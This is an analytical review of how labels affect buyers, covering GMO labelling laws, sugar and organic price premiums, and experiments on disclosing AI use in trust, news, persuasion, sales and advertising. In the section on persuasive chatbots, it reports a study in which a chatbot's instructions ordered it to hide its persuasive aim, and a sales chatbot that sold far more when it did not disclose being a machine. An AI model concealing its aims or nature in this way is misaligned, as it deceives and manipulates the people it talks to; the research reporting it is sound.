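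The soup data allow a rough conversion of the Vermont sales results into a price that can be compared with a premium. In the 2020 analysis, a price rise of 10 cents cut soup sales by about 5%. A 5.4% fall is therefore what one would expect if a product costing about \$2 had become 10 cents more expensive. By this measure, the law made the soup worth about 5% less to the average Vermonter. If the whole reaction came from the third of people who noticed the label, the soup was worth about 15% less to them. Both figures are far below 40%, although they miss any reaction that shoppers in Oregon and Washington shared.

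There are several reasons for the gap, and not all of them imply that survey respondents lied. Respondents all see the label, whereas most Vermonters never did. They choose between GM and non-GM versions of the same product, but a real shop may not stock both. They also give up nothing by claiming to care. A review of 51 studies found that the estimated premium for non-GM food depended mainly on how researchers asked about it, which would be unlikely if people had a fixed amount in mind. In real shops, the shoppers most averse to GM food have already switched to products with a non-GMO seal, so few remain who would be put off by a new label.

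A similar gap appears in politics. Polls have found that about nine in ten Americans want GM food labelled. Yet when four states voted on labelling between 2012 and 2014, it lost every time, by 31 percentage points in Colorado and by 837 votes out of 1.5 million in Oregon. Opponents' advertising may explain some of this, but a preference that a few weeks of advertising can reverse is also unlikely to change what people buy every week.

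Labeling laws can change what companies do even if shoppers don't respond. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that food makers reacted to Vermont's labeling law by replacing some GM beet sugar with cane sugar.

### The federal standard

The law that overrode Vermont's created a National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard, which became compulsory on 1 January 2022. Its label is milder than Vermont's and uses the word "bioengineered", which many shoppers may not connect with GMOs. Companies could use a line of text, an official symbol, a QR code or an invitation to request details by text message. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) also exempted highly refined ingredients, such as sugar, starch and oil from GM crops, if tests could no longer detect modified genetic material in them. Penn State's *Mandatory labeling on genetically engineered foods may reduce customer purchases* says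 the threshold for disclosure rose from Vermont's 0.9% to 5%. Fan therefore expected a smaller effect on sales than in Vermont, and Adalja and colleagues expected no significant short-run effect unless new campaigns accompanied the label.

Retailers and consumer groups sued in 2020, and on 31 October 2025 a federal appeals court agreed with much of their case. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Provisions of USDA’s Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule*, the judges held that the statute covers food that contains modified genetic material, and that failing to detect any doesn't prove that none is there. The USDA may still set a minimum amount if it can justify the figure with evidence. The court let the word "bioengineered" stand but rejected the QR codes and text messages. *USDA’s Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (Lenz, 2025) reports that the old rules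 stayed in force in the meantime.

On 3 August 2026 the lower court ordered that the exemption for undetectable material and both electronic options will lapse on 1 January 2028, according to Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026). The USDA had asked for 2029 so that it could write new rules first, but the judge refused. Unless the USDA acts before the 2028 deadline, a soft drink sweetened with syrup from GM corn, or a biscuit made with GM canola oil, may need visible words or a symbol that it does not need now.

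The new rules would let researchers run a better experiment, comparing foods that gain a visible label in 2028 with similar foods that have carried one since 2022. This would separate the label's effect from that of local news about it. Researchers could not repeat the comparison between Vermont and Oregon, because the rules apply to every state at once.

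## What organic and non-GMO labels did to prices and suppliers

Vermont shoppers barely changed what they bought, but food manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid a GMO label, and the manufacturers' suppliers gained or lost far more than any shopper did. Manufacturers and supermarkets decide which products are sold, so their guesses about how shoppers will react can matter more than what shoppers actually do.

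### How a label splits a market

Buyers who think two products are the same won't pay extra for either. An absence label such as "non-GMO" gives some of them a reason to insist on one version, but that version earns a premium only if it is in short supply.

Suppose a country's refiners sell 60 truckloads of beet sugar and 40 of cane sugar a day, and quotas fix both amounts. Some food makers start buying only cane so they can label their products "non-GMO". If they need 30 truckloads, refiners have to sell the other 10 to food makers who won't pay more for cane than for beet. A refiner who charged the non-GMO buyers more would lose them to another with cane to spare, so both sugars still sell at the same price. If the non-GMO buyers need 50 truckloads, they bid up the price of cane until some of them give up. The other food makers want only 50 of the 60 truckloads of beet, so the price of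 beet falls.

The premium goes to whoever owns the scarce version, even if it costs no more to make. Sugar is a simple case because cane and beet already go through separate factories. For most foods, someone has to pay to keep the two versions apart. Venus and Wesseler (2015), in *Evolution of European GM-Free Standards*, explain that GM-free sellers need every seed supplier, farmer, handler and processor in the chain to use non-GM inputs, and must recover the cost of segregation, checks and certification through a higher price. Strict rules can make that impossible. A German dairy, Upländer Bauernmolkerei, launched GM-free milk in 2005 but soon gave up because the rules had no workable allowance for accidental traces. Germany loosened the rules in 2008. Small firms then adopted the label, and larger ones followed, mostly under pressure from campaigners.

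### The price of beet sugar

Almost all American sugar beets are genetically modified to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, but in 2016 no American sugarcane was. Refined sugar from the two crops is chemically identical, and for years food makers bought whichever was cheaper.

Hershey, one of the country's biggest sugar users, began switching its Kisses and milk chocolate from beet to cane sugar in 2015 and had finished by the following spring, according to Connecticut Public's *As Big Candy Ditches GMOs, Sugar Beet Farmers Hit A Sour Patch*. Campbell's, General Mills, Kellogg's and ConAgra announced similar moves. Andrew Beyer, a Minnesota beet farmer who part-owns the cooperative American Crystal Sugar, was shocked to hear at its annual meeting that between a third and a half of its customers were going non-GMO. But Duane Grant, chairman of the beet processor Amalgamated Sugar, said in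 DTN's *GMOs* (2016) that the issue was overblown and that beet refiners were selling all their sugar at the same prices as cane.

Carter and Schaefer (2018), in *Impacts of Mandatory GE Food Labeling*, estimated how Vermont's labeling law affected American sugar prices. Before the law took effect in July 2016, a 1% change in the world price of refined sugar went with a 0.84% change in the American price of both beet and cane sugar. They applied that relationship to world prices over the 12 months after the law took effect to estimate what American sugar would have cost without it. World prices were a suitable baseline because buyers abroad had no reason to respond to the law.

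They estimated that refined sugar would have averaged 35.03 cents a pound without the law. With it, cane averaged 35.38 cents, 1.0% more, and beet 30.54 cents, 12.8% less. (The manuscript's text swaps the first two figures, but its percentages work only in this order.) Beet processors lost about \$435 million over the year and cane refiners gained about \$40 million. Most of the difference went to food makers who still used beet sugar and paid less for it. Cane growers seem to have gained nothing. The price of raw cane had moved almost exactly with the price of refined cane until July 2016 and then stopped following it, so the refiners probably kept the premium.

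The estimate for beet is much firmer than the one for cane. In Carter and Schaefer's alternative models, the beet discount ranges from 10% to 16%, while the cane premium ranges from 1% to 13%. The highest figures come from a model that accounts for limits on Mexican sugar imports, which began in December 2015, just before the two prices diverged. Those figures are hard to believe because, if the two sugars would otherwise have cost the same, a 16% discount and a 13% premium would make cane about 35% more expensive than beet, and the gap never exceeded 27%.

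Still, the import limits are a serious rival explanation, because all imported sugar is cane. McConnell, a government economist, attributed the gap to very tight cane supplies and ample beet stocks in *U.S. wholesale beet and cane sugar prices return to more similar levels* (2018). That is compatible with a labelling effect, since food makers rushing to buy cane would also make it scarce. Later events help to distinguish the two explanations.

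| Date | Cane price above beet price, cents per pound |
|---|---|
| 2008 to 2015 | Never more than 2 |
| October 2016 | 5.5 |
| March 2017 | Nearly 8 |
| September 2017 | 2.5 |
| January 2018 | About 2 |

Food makers went back to cheaper beet sugar because Vermont's law was gone by the end of July 2016 and they had no label to avoid, according to Baking Business' *Tight supplies amid record sugar production*. Early in the 2017–18 season, beet deliveries were 11.5% higher than a year before and cane deliveries were 4.6% lower. This suggests that the law caused much of the price gap between the two sugars. The gap kept widening for eight months after the law ended, but a delay isn't surprising because many food makers price their sugar a year ahead. Other causes can also produce a gap. In autumn 2025, Czapp's *Demand continues to perplex US sugar market* reported that beet sugar had again been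 selling at a wide discount, and didn't connect the discount with labels.

Carter and Schaefer had thought the change might last, because a company that returned to GM ingredients would seem to be lowering its quality and would invite attacks from campaigners. In Agri-Pulse's *Imbalance between beet and cane sugar spurs concern*, McConnell also said it was "not just a temporary blip". The price gap closed anyway, though Hershey and other well-known brands may have stayed with cane. In the truckload example, the premium disappears once the insistent buyers need 40 truckloads or fewer, even if the most determined buyers all still insist.

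### Why a manufacturer switches for a few customers

Vermont's GMO labeling law could disturb the national sugar market, despite the state's small size, partly because a factory usually supplies several states from one recipe. If a shop in Vermont sold a packet meant for New Hampshire, the manufacturer could still owe the fine. Changing the sugar also costs very little per packet. A chocolate bar might have 24 grams of sugar, about a nineteenth of a pound, so if cane sugar costs 5 cents a pound more, switching to it adds roughly a quarter of a cent. For a maker who earns 30 cents on each bar, that is worthwhile even if a GMO label would put off only 1 customer in 100.

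Hershey's motive is less clear. Connecticut Public linked the switch to companies that wanted to advertise their products as non-GMO, a voluntary label, and Hershey began switching more than a year before Vermont's law took effect. Carter and Schaefer, however, cite several firms that blamed Vermont's law directly. Both motives probably played a part, but demand for cane sugar fell after the law lapsed, which suggests that the compulsory label had the larger effect.

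Lusk's Vermont survey had found softer attitudes to GM food after labelling. In *Market Impacts of GMO Labeling*, he wrote that shoppers would probably still avoid labelled products, which gives manufacturers a reason to avoid GM ingredients. A label can therefore reduce people's concern about an ingredient and still shrink the market for it.

Shoppers got little in return. Carter and Schaefer point out that organic and GM-free products were already on sale before the law, so shoppers could already avoid GMOs. The law might even have harmed the environment. Beyer said he sprayed his GM beets with Roundup a few times a season and one other chemical once, but that with non-GMO beets he would have to go back to spraying a mixture of five or six weedkillers about every 10 days. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was also describing how he used to farm.

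### Why GM food disappeared from European shops

The market changed more drastically in Europe. Choices (2003), an American agricultural economics magazine, reports that a tomato purée from California went on sale in Britain in 1996, voluntarily labelled as genetically engineered. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold very well. Later that year GM soybeans arrived, and Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against them. The EU made labels compulsory in 1997. By 2003 it was "virtually impossible" to find a product labelled as GM in the EU or in Japan, which had a similar rule.

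The EU said the label was meant to give shoppers an informed choice, but manufacturers expected shoppers to read it as a warning. They therefore changed their ingredients to stay under the labelling threshold, much as American food makers later did with sugar. Supermarkets had another reason to refuse GM food, because a campaign group could single out one chain by name. A chain that stocked a labelled product would earn a little from shoppers who wanted a lower price and take all the bad publicity.

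Shops' fear of standing alone showed more clearly later, when some wanted to drop their GM-free policies. Britain's large supermarkets had promised poultry and eggs from animals raised without GM feed. In 2012 and 2013 all of them except Waitrose dropped that promise, led by Tesco, the biggest. Venus and Wesseler argue that each chain's exit made the next one safer, since customers had almost nowhere else to go. German poultry producers tried to abandon GM-free production as a group in 2014, but the largest, Wiesenhof, returned to it after Greenpeace attacked the company.

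The consumer campaign group foodwatch (2025), which supports the European rules, instead sees the lack of GM food as a victory for consumers. It says there are almost no GMOs in food sold for people in the EU because consumers "consistently refused to buy them". However, British shoppers did buy the clearly labelled GM tomato purée when it cost less, and a French experiment cited by Carter and Gruère (2003) also found that some consumers would accept GM food at a lower price. The purée went on sale before the campaign against GM soybeans, though, so it might have failed a year later.

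Carter and Gruère replied to the philosophers Robert Streiffer and Alan Rubel, who had defended compulsory labels on grounds of autonomy. They agreed that a label gives people more control than no label, because someone who objects to GM food can be sure of avoiding it. But they argued that a voluntary "non-GMO" label does this too, and leaves both GM and non-GM food on sale. The European rule would benefit shoppers as a whole only if everyone were willing to pay to avoid GM food.

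Labels weren't the only reason labelled GM food vanished from European shops. Europeans had recently learned that they could catch mad cow disease from beef after officials had said they couldn't, and from 1998 the EU stopped approving new GM crops. The best evidence that labels mattered is that shops kept selling meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed, which need no label in the EU. GM-free versions of these foods spread much more slowly than labelled GM food had vanished. By about 2015 almost all Austrian milk and eggs were GM-free, but less than 10% of German milk was. The same shoppers and campaigners seem to have reacted quite differently depending on whether the law required a label, although some people object to eating GMOs but not to eating products from animals fed on them.

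Germany's discount chains also complicate the theory of unraveling. Aldi and Lidl had agreements with suppliers to keep some food GM-free but didn't say so on the packet. They added a label only when two rivals announced plans to do so. Venus and Wesseler argue that the unlabeled agreements let the chains put off deciding whether to label, since a label costs more than an agreement and a shop that drops a label may damage its reputation.

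### What organic food costs and who earns the premium

Organic food is the largest market built on a process label. Americans spent \$70.1 billion on it in 2025, or 6.1% of all their food spending, according to the Organic Trade Association's figures in Organic Grower (2026). Sales grew by 6.9%, about twice as fast as the overall market. Worldwide sales of organic food and drink reached €145 billion in 2024, about two-fifths of it in the United States, according to FiBL's *Global organic market hits all time high in 2024* (2026).

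A gallon of organic milk cost \$4.81 on average in American shops in February 2025, 38% more than the \$3.49 for ordinary milk, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Organic Farming Earning Potential*. If all organic food carried the same premium, its 6.1% share of food spending would be about 4.5% of the food people buy by quantity.

Much of the premium covers higher costs. USDA Economic Research Service's *Organic Dairy Farms Realized Both Higher Costs and Higher Gross and Net* reports that organic milk cost about 50% more to produce than ordinary milk in 2016. Larger farms produced organic milk at a much lower cost. On farms with 10 to 49 cows, 100 pounds of organic milk cost \$48.87 to produce, compared with \$33.54 for ordinary milk. On farms with 100 to 199 cows, the organic cost fell to \$35.82. Organic milk sells for much the same price regardless of farm size, so farms with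 larger herds keep more of the premium. *Certified organic food production, financial performance, and farm size* found a similar pattern in a 2012 national survey of farms, where certification added most to sales and income on farms that were already doing best.

Fees are a much smaller burden than production costs, but they also weigh more on small farms.

| Farm or charge | Cost |
|---|---|
| Small, simple farm, total per year | Under \$1,500 |
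| Mid-sized farm, total per year | \$1,500 to \$3,000 |
| Dairy farm with \$100,000 of organic sales, before inspection | \$1,100 to \$1,500 |
| Washington State renewal, up to \$25,000 of organic income | \$250 |
| Inspector's time in 2026, one certifier | \$90 an hour, plus \$50 an hour for travel |

The first two rows come from Abundant Montana's *MYTHBUSTER* and the third from Rodale Institute's *Organic certification costs*. Both groups promote organic farming, so their estimates may be low. The other figures are published charges from the Washington Administrative Code's *Certification fee schedule* and CCOF's *Inspection Billing Rate Updates*. The certifier OCIA International (2026) charges members user fees of \$200 to \$5,000 a year, on top of its other charges. A business with \$10,000 of organic sales therefore pays at least 2% of them in user fees, while one with \$5 million pays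 no more than 0.1%.

Even 2% is small compared with the cost of farming organically. For a farm with 30 cows that each give 15,000 pounds of milk a year, the extra cost of \$15.33 per 100 pounds comes to about \$69,000 a year, dozens of times the certification bill. The cost of separate feed and land probably keeps more small farms out of the organic market than the paperwork does.

Farms that sell less than \$5,000 a year don't need organic certification. For other farms, a federal programme repays 75% of certification costs, up to \$750 for each category, such as crops or livestock, according to the University of Kentucky Center for Crop Diversification. Because of the cap, a farm with a \$3,000 bill for one category gets back only a quarter of it. The National Organic Coalition's *Persistence Is Powerful* reports that the 2025 payments arrived a year late.

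Despite these disadvantages, small family farms held over 40% of organic land in 2024, compared with 24% for large family farms, according to government figures in Agri Marketing's *USDA*. Dimitri, Pressman and Oberholtzer, in *Organic Certification and Farmer Resiliency*, count more than 10,000 organic processors and distributors in 2024, up from 2,700 in 2004, though a handful of them may sell most of the food. Big conventional companies have also entered the organic market. General Mills bought the organic brand Annie's in 2014, and ordinary grocery chains, including Walmart and Target, sold more than half of all organic food in 2021.

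Demand also hasn't brought much more land into organic farming. American farmers' organic sales rose by 28% between 2021 and 2025, to \$14.34 billion, while their organic land shrank by 2%, according to Good (2026), in *U.S. Organic Farm Sales Reach $14.3B Even as Acreage Shrinks 2%*. The survey behind these figures doesn't separate the effects of higher prices, larger harvests and a shift towards eggs and fruit, so inflation may account for much of the rise in sales.

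### Whether the premium follows health

Tom Chapman of the Organic Trade Association took the growth in sales as a sign that shoppers "are prioritizing their health and the planet". Yet the organic standard mostly covers how farmers work. It bans GMOs and many pesticides and requires more space for animals, but it doesn't require food to contain more vitamins or fewer calories. People who think organic food must also be more nutritious or lower in calories are showing a halo effect, in which one good quality leads them to assume others. The shoppers who judged fair-trade products to be lower in calories made the same kind of mistake.

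People also misread GM-free labels. A German survey that Venus and Wesseler cite found that people's expectations of the label differed considerably from its requirements. Some shoppers think "GM-free" on milk or meat means that the animal itself isn't genetically modified, but the label describes what the animal ate, and only for part of its life. Before a farmer can sell GM-free milk, the cow must have gone without GM feed for two weeks in Austria, three months in Germany and six months in France. In the US, the U.S. Beet Sugar Industry complained to regulators that companies use "non-GMO" to suggest that food is healthier or safer. The industry had a financial interest in complaining, since it had lost a great deal of money because of the label, but the sea salt experiment also supports the complaint, because non-GMO salt can't be healthier than any other salt.

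Beliefs like these don't show how much of the price depends on them. Sugar provides better evidence because cane and beet sugar are the same substance, so a health difference can't explain a gap between their prices. Such a gap opened around the time of a labelling law and closed within two years.

Organic food is harder to judge. Limits on pesticides might make some of it safer, so shoppers who pay extra for that reason aren't necessarily mistaken. But the premium isn't evidence that they are right, because organic milk costs more to produce and would sell for more whether or not it was healthier. The seal is also the same on every carton, so a farmer who far exceeds the standard, and produces safer milk as a result, earns no more from the seal than one who barely meets it.

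## How people respond when told that AI was used

Researchers had to infer the effects of food labels from sales records. AI labels are easier to test, because an experimenter can show two groups the same work and tell only one that AI made it. Any difference between the groups must then come from the label or from chance. Such experiments have found effects ranging from none to a fall in sales of about 80%.

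### Trust in people who admit to using AI

University of Arizona professors Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, disclosing AI use lowered trust in whoever disclosed it, according to the university's own account (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it.

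Softening the admission didn't help much. Trust still fell when people explained that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the output. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves. The penalty appeared under both voluntary and compulsory disclosure, as LeeYouk (2026) notes in *Unspectacular Feed*, even though nobody can read much into a statement that everyone has to make.

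In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) studied why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They analysed people's written answers to interview questions, then ran an experiment with invented scenarios. Participants who learned of the AI use thought that the person was working in a less normal way, was less committed to the job and had produced something less authentic. Some of these beliefs may be correct. A designer who types a request into an image generator has probably spent less effort than one who draws, and a client who is paying partly for effort has learned something true. The fall in trust therefore reflects both stigma and informed preference, and these experiments can't separate the two.

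Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance with an AI detector. This favors disclosure only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. For example, if a client's trust in a designer falls by 20% after disclosure and by 30% after exposure (the second figure is invented, since Ober gives none), a designer who keeps quiet loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds.

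People have difficulty detecting AI use by eye. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people tried to say which of 50 pictures a human had made. The median respondent got 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Grossman's theory of unraveling assumes that buyers treat nondisclosure as bad news. If an audience believes that undisclosed work was made by a person, only people who disclose their AI use lose the audience's trust.

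More detailed disclosure may not help either. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which news articles carried no disclosure, a single line or a detailed statement, for both light and heavy uses of AI. According to LeeYouk's summary, detailed disclosures led readers to check sources more often but lowered their trust and subscriptions, even though readers preferred the detail. Defenders of a right to know could count this as a partial success, since readers who check sources are using the information, but a newspaper that needs subscribers would see it differently.

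The reason for using AI seems to matter too. LeeYouk cites a study by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to AI-generated news images when told the purpose was to protect someone's privacy rather than to save money. Even so, people trusted the news organisation less than when it used photographs.

### Whether a labelled article seems accurate

Most of this research uses volunteers from online panels, who may not be typical. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead studied 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited at randomly chosen addresses. In mid-2024 each participant read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying ChatGPT had generated it.

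The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about the same as one reader in six rating it one point lower. Readers' interest in learning more about the policy also fell, by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. The label barely changed their support for the policy or their general worry about misinformation in online news.

Wang and colleagues also gave half the participants a short, neutral introduction to generative AI before the article. Contrary to their expectations, this made the label less damaging. Based on their figures, the label lowered the article's score by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the introduction and about 0.08 among those who had. More than half of those who read it said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. Part of the penalty was apparently a reaction to something unfamiliar,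 much as a bare "contains" label on food had a more negative effect than the same label with an explanation.

Wang and colleagues' finding that worry didn't spread is weaker than it sounds, because they asked about misinformation in general but didn't ask anyone to judge a second, unlabelled article. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this with images. Its 1,354 participants rated the truth of true and false news posts illustrated with AI-generated or human-made pictures.

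Labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, as lawmakers had hoped. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. Participants seem to have used the label to judge whether a claim was true, when it only describes how someone made the picture. People who do this could be misled by a genuine photograph of an old flood posted as if it were today's. Similarly, in the produce experiment by Yeh and colleagues, seeing fruit labelled GM made shoppers trust unlabelled fruit more.

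That inference is riskier online, because many AI images carry no label. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded content with standard technical signals of its AI origin. The platforms labelled only 61% of it, and only a third of a separate sample of deepfakes that experts had identified.

### Whether people resist a labelled argument

An article can seem less accurate to readers and still persuade them. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*) gave 1,601 Americans a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

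The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points either way. The label didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the messages were, which conflicts with the British result. The wording may explain the conflict, because "expert AI model" suggests expertise in a way that "ChatGPT" doesn't. Gallegos and colleagues chose obscure policies on which few people had firm views, so that the messages would be persuasive enough for a label to be able to reduce their effect.

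*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found the same result in live conversations. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It ran in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's rule on disclosing chatbots took effect. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw the EU's "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner during it. A third saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its aim.

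| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label failed even though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. It gave them almost no new information, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they were talking to an AI. The instructions did contain new information, and people who read them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

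Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that regulation should cover what a system is meant to do as well as what it is. Their experiment supports this for the instruction card as a whole, but can't show which part of the card caused the effect. People who saw the instructions also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties against it, so few campaigns would publish their instructions voluntarily. The effect might fade once people had seen many such cards.

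### Sales and clicks

The most-cited figure on AI disclosure comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. The calls offered loan renewals to customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as the company's proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

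For every 10 customers an inexperienced worker sold to, the undisclosed chatbot would have sold to about 40 in the same number of calls, and the disclosed one to about 8. Without disclosure, the chatbot was one of the company's best sellers. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic than other customers thought the same chatbot was.

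Luo and colleagues found that disclosing late in the call reduced the loss, and they suggested doing so. A European company could no longer follow that advice, because the AI Act requires disclosure from the start of the first interaction. Luo and colleagues also found a smaller penalty among customers who had used AI before, which is one reason to doubt that the 80% loss still holds now that more than a billion people use AI. The chatbot they studied followed a highly structured script and predates modern language models.

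Newer trials show that chatbots can increase sales even when they disclose that they are AI. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales chatbot, on 100 websites from May to September 2026. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no chatbot, Javo or a rival model. Both chatbots introduced themselves as AI shopping assistants. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot. On the 20 sites that also had human staff answering chats, 11.26% of the visitors who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person.

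The trial had no undisclosed chatbot, so it doesn't measure the effect of disclosure directly. Still, it makes an 80% penalty for disclosure very hard to believe, because an undisclosed Javo would then have had to win over about 55% of the people it talked to. Javo's maker ran the trial, which is a reason for some caution. A more interesting problem is that visitors chose whether to chat. Those who dislike AI could ignore the chatbot, whereas Luo's customers got a phone call from a machine. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers an earlier trial with 44,000 online shoppers who had asked for help before buying. According to Tannenbaum, the chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service, but that trial didn't vary disclosure either.

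Advertisements still seem to get far fewer clicks when people are told that AI made them. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarises experiments by Anindya Ghose, Hyesoo Lee and two co-authors, in which ads made entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts. Telling people that AI had made an ad cut its click-through rate by 31.5%. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* adds that this figure came from a field test on Google's display network, which used unlabelled human ads as the comparison.

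The size of the label's effect depends on which ad the drop is measured against. Suppose a human-made ad gets 1,000 clicks and the AI-made one gets 1,190 without a label. If the drop is relative to the human-made ad, the labelled AI ad gets 685 clicks, 42% fewer than without the label. If the drop is relative to the unlabelled AI ad, the labelled one gets about 815. In both cases, an advertiser who must disclose AI use does better with the human-made ad, at least if only clicks matter and the AI ad isn't much cheaper to make.

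People may also react to ads that they only suspect were made with AI. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, studied 4,633 ads that companies ran in 2023 on Taboola, an advertising platform that didn't disclose which images came from AI. They compared AI and human images that the same advertiser had launched on the same day in the same campaign. On average the two did equally well, but AI images got more clicks than human ones only when people didn't take them for AI. People may have been avoiding AI, or they may have disliked the pictures themselves, since garish colours were one of the things that made an image look artificial.

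More than 45% of the AI images looked human-made. Of the AI images, these are the most likely to count as deepfakes under the EU AI Act if they show a plausible person or place. The Act's labelling duty would therefore tend to apply to the most effective AI ads and not to the obviously artificial ones.

### What people pay

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human than for work generated by AI. They might not do so in practice. People in surveys also said they would pay much more for non-GMO food, but shoppers in Vermont didn't.

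Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested the claim with real money. Of their 1,025 participants, 296 designed simple computer games and then bid on other people's, 180 were creative professionals who only designed, and 549 only bid. Each designer started from a plain black-and-white game and sent three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For games with no human designer, a language model wrote a single paragraph of ideas and passed it to the same coding agent.

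Bidders tried each game, then bid up to a dollar to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. The random-price auction was designed to reward honest bids. Some bidders learned who had designed each game and others didn't.

| What bidders knew | How much more they bid for games designed by AI alone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the designer | 6.8 cents |
| Whether a person or an AI designed the game | 6.0 cents |

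Bidders rated the games designed by AI alone higher and bid more for them, and disclosure changed this premium by only 0.8 cents, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.79). Inattention doesn't explain this, because informed bidders correctly recalled the designer of 92.8% of the games. Uninformed bidders hadn't already guessed the designers either, since on average they gave the AI's games a 59.3% chance of having a human designer and the human's games 58.2%. Telling bidders that their money would go to the human who had designed the game also made no difference.

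This experiment's margin of error, worked out from the p-value, is about 6 cents in either direction. The average bid for an AI game was 47 cents in the study where designers were also bidders, so the data rule out a discount of 40% but not one of 15%.

A second, more serious limit is that the human designers also used AI. Bidders knew this because the label attributed each game to either "another participant who worked with an AI" or "an AI on its own". Someone who objects to any use of AI would have had no reason to prefer either. The experiment therefore tests whether people will pay for human involvement, but it doesn't test an "AI-free" label or a disclosure label that treats both games alike.

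People can sincerely dislike AI art and still enjoy it when they don't know AI made it. In the picture test that Chen and colleagues analysed, 9,152 respondents named a favourite picture and had also judged whether a human or AI made it. They judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other respondents judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. Among the respondents most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, between a third and two-fifths chose an AI picture and believed a human had made it. Some people who would pay more for human work would therefore pay the higher price for AI work.

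### What separates the large effects from the small ones

| What people decided | Personal service? | Could they judge the quality first? | Effect of disclosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to renew a loan after a sales call | Yes | Hardly | Sales down about 80% |
| Whether to click on an advertisement | No | No | Clicks down 31.5% |
| How far to trust a professor, a firm or a designer | Mostly | Hardly | Trust down 16% to 20% |
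| How accurate a news article was | No | Hardly | Rating down by 4% of the scale |
| Whether to change their mind about a policy | No | Partly, by weighing the argument | None detected |
| What to bid for a short computer game | No | Yes, by playing it | None detected |

People's responses may depend more on what they give up by refusing than on whether the choice is real. Someone who hangs up on a sales call or scrolls past an ad gives up nothing they can see, while a bidder who turned down an AI game because of its origin would have ended up with a duller one. The usual explanation is that people exaggerate in surveys and behave differently when money is involved. That fits the gap between the 72.9% and the game auction, but it doesn't explain why the two largest effects in the table are in real behaviour.

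Personal services fit the pattern fairly well. A student wants the professor to have read the essay, and a borrower wants to speak to someone who understands the loan, so human attention is part of what they are getting. A stranger's one-minute game involves no such relationship. Ads fit less well, because they aren't personal either and their clicks still fell by almost a third.

People's responses to AI disclosure seem to depend most on whether they can judge quality for themselves. Bidders who had played a game knew whether it was fun, so they didn't need to infer its quality from the label "designed by an AI". People looking at an ad can't try the product, and a customer on the phone can't easily tell whether the caller knows much about loans, so they rely on their beliefs about AI. The persuasion experiments don't fit this explanation well, since most readers can't check claims about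 drug imports. Perhaps readers feel they can judge a clear argument for themselves.

These six comparisons differ in too many other ways to show whether a label mainly fills a gap in what buyers know. Familiarity with AI may also explain the different results. It shrank the penalty for the customers in Luo's study and, in effect, for the readers in Wang's, but Schilke and Reimann found the loss of trust even among frequent users. A better test would repeat the game auction, with some bidders bidding before they play and some games made without AI. If the label mainly fills a gap in what buyers know, it should lower bids made before playing, and bids should recover once people have played.

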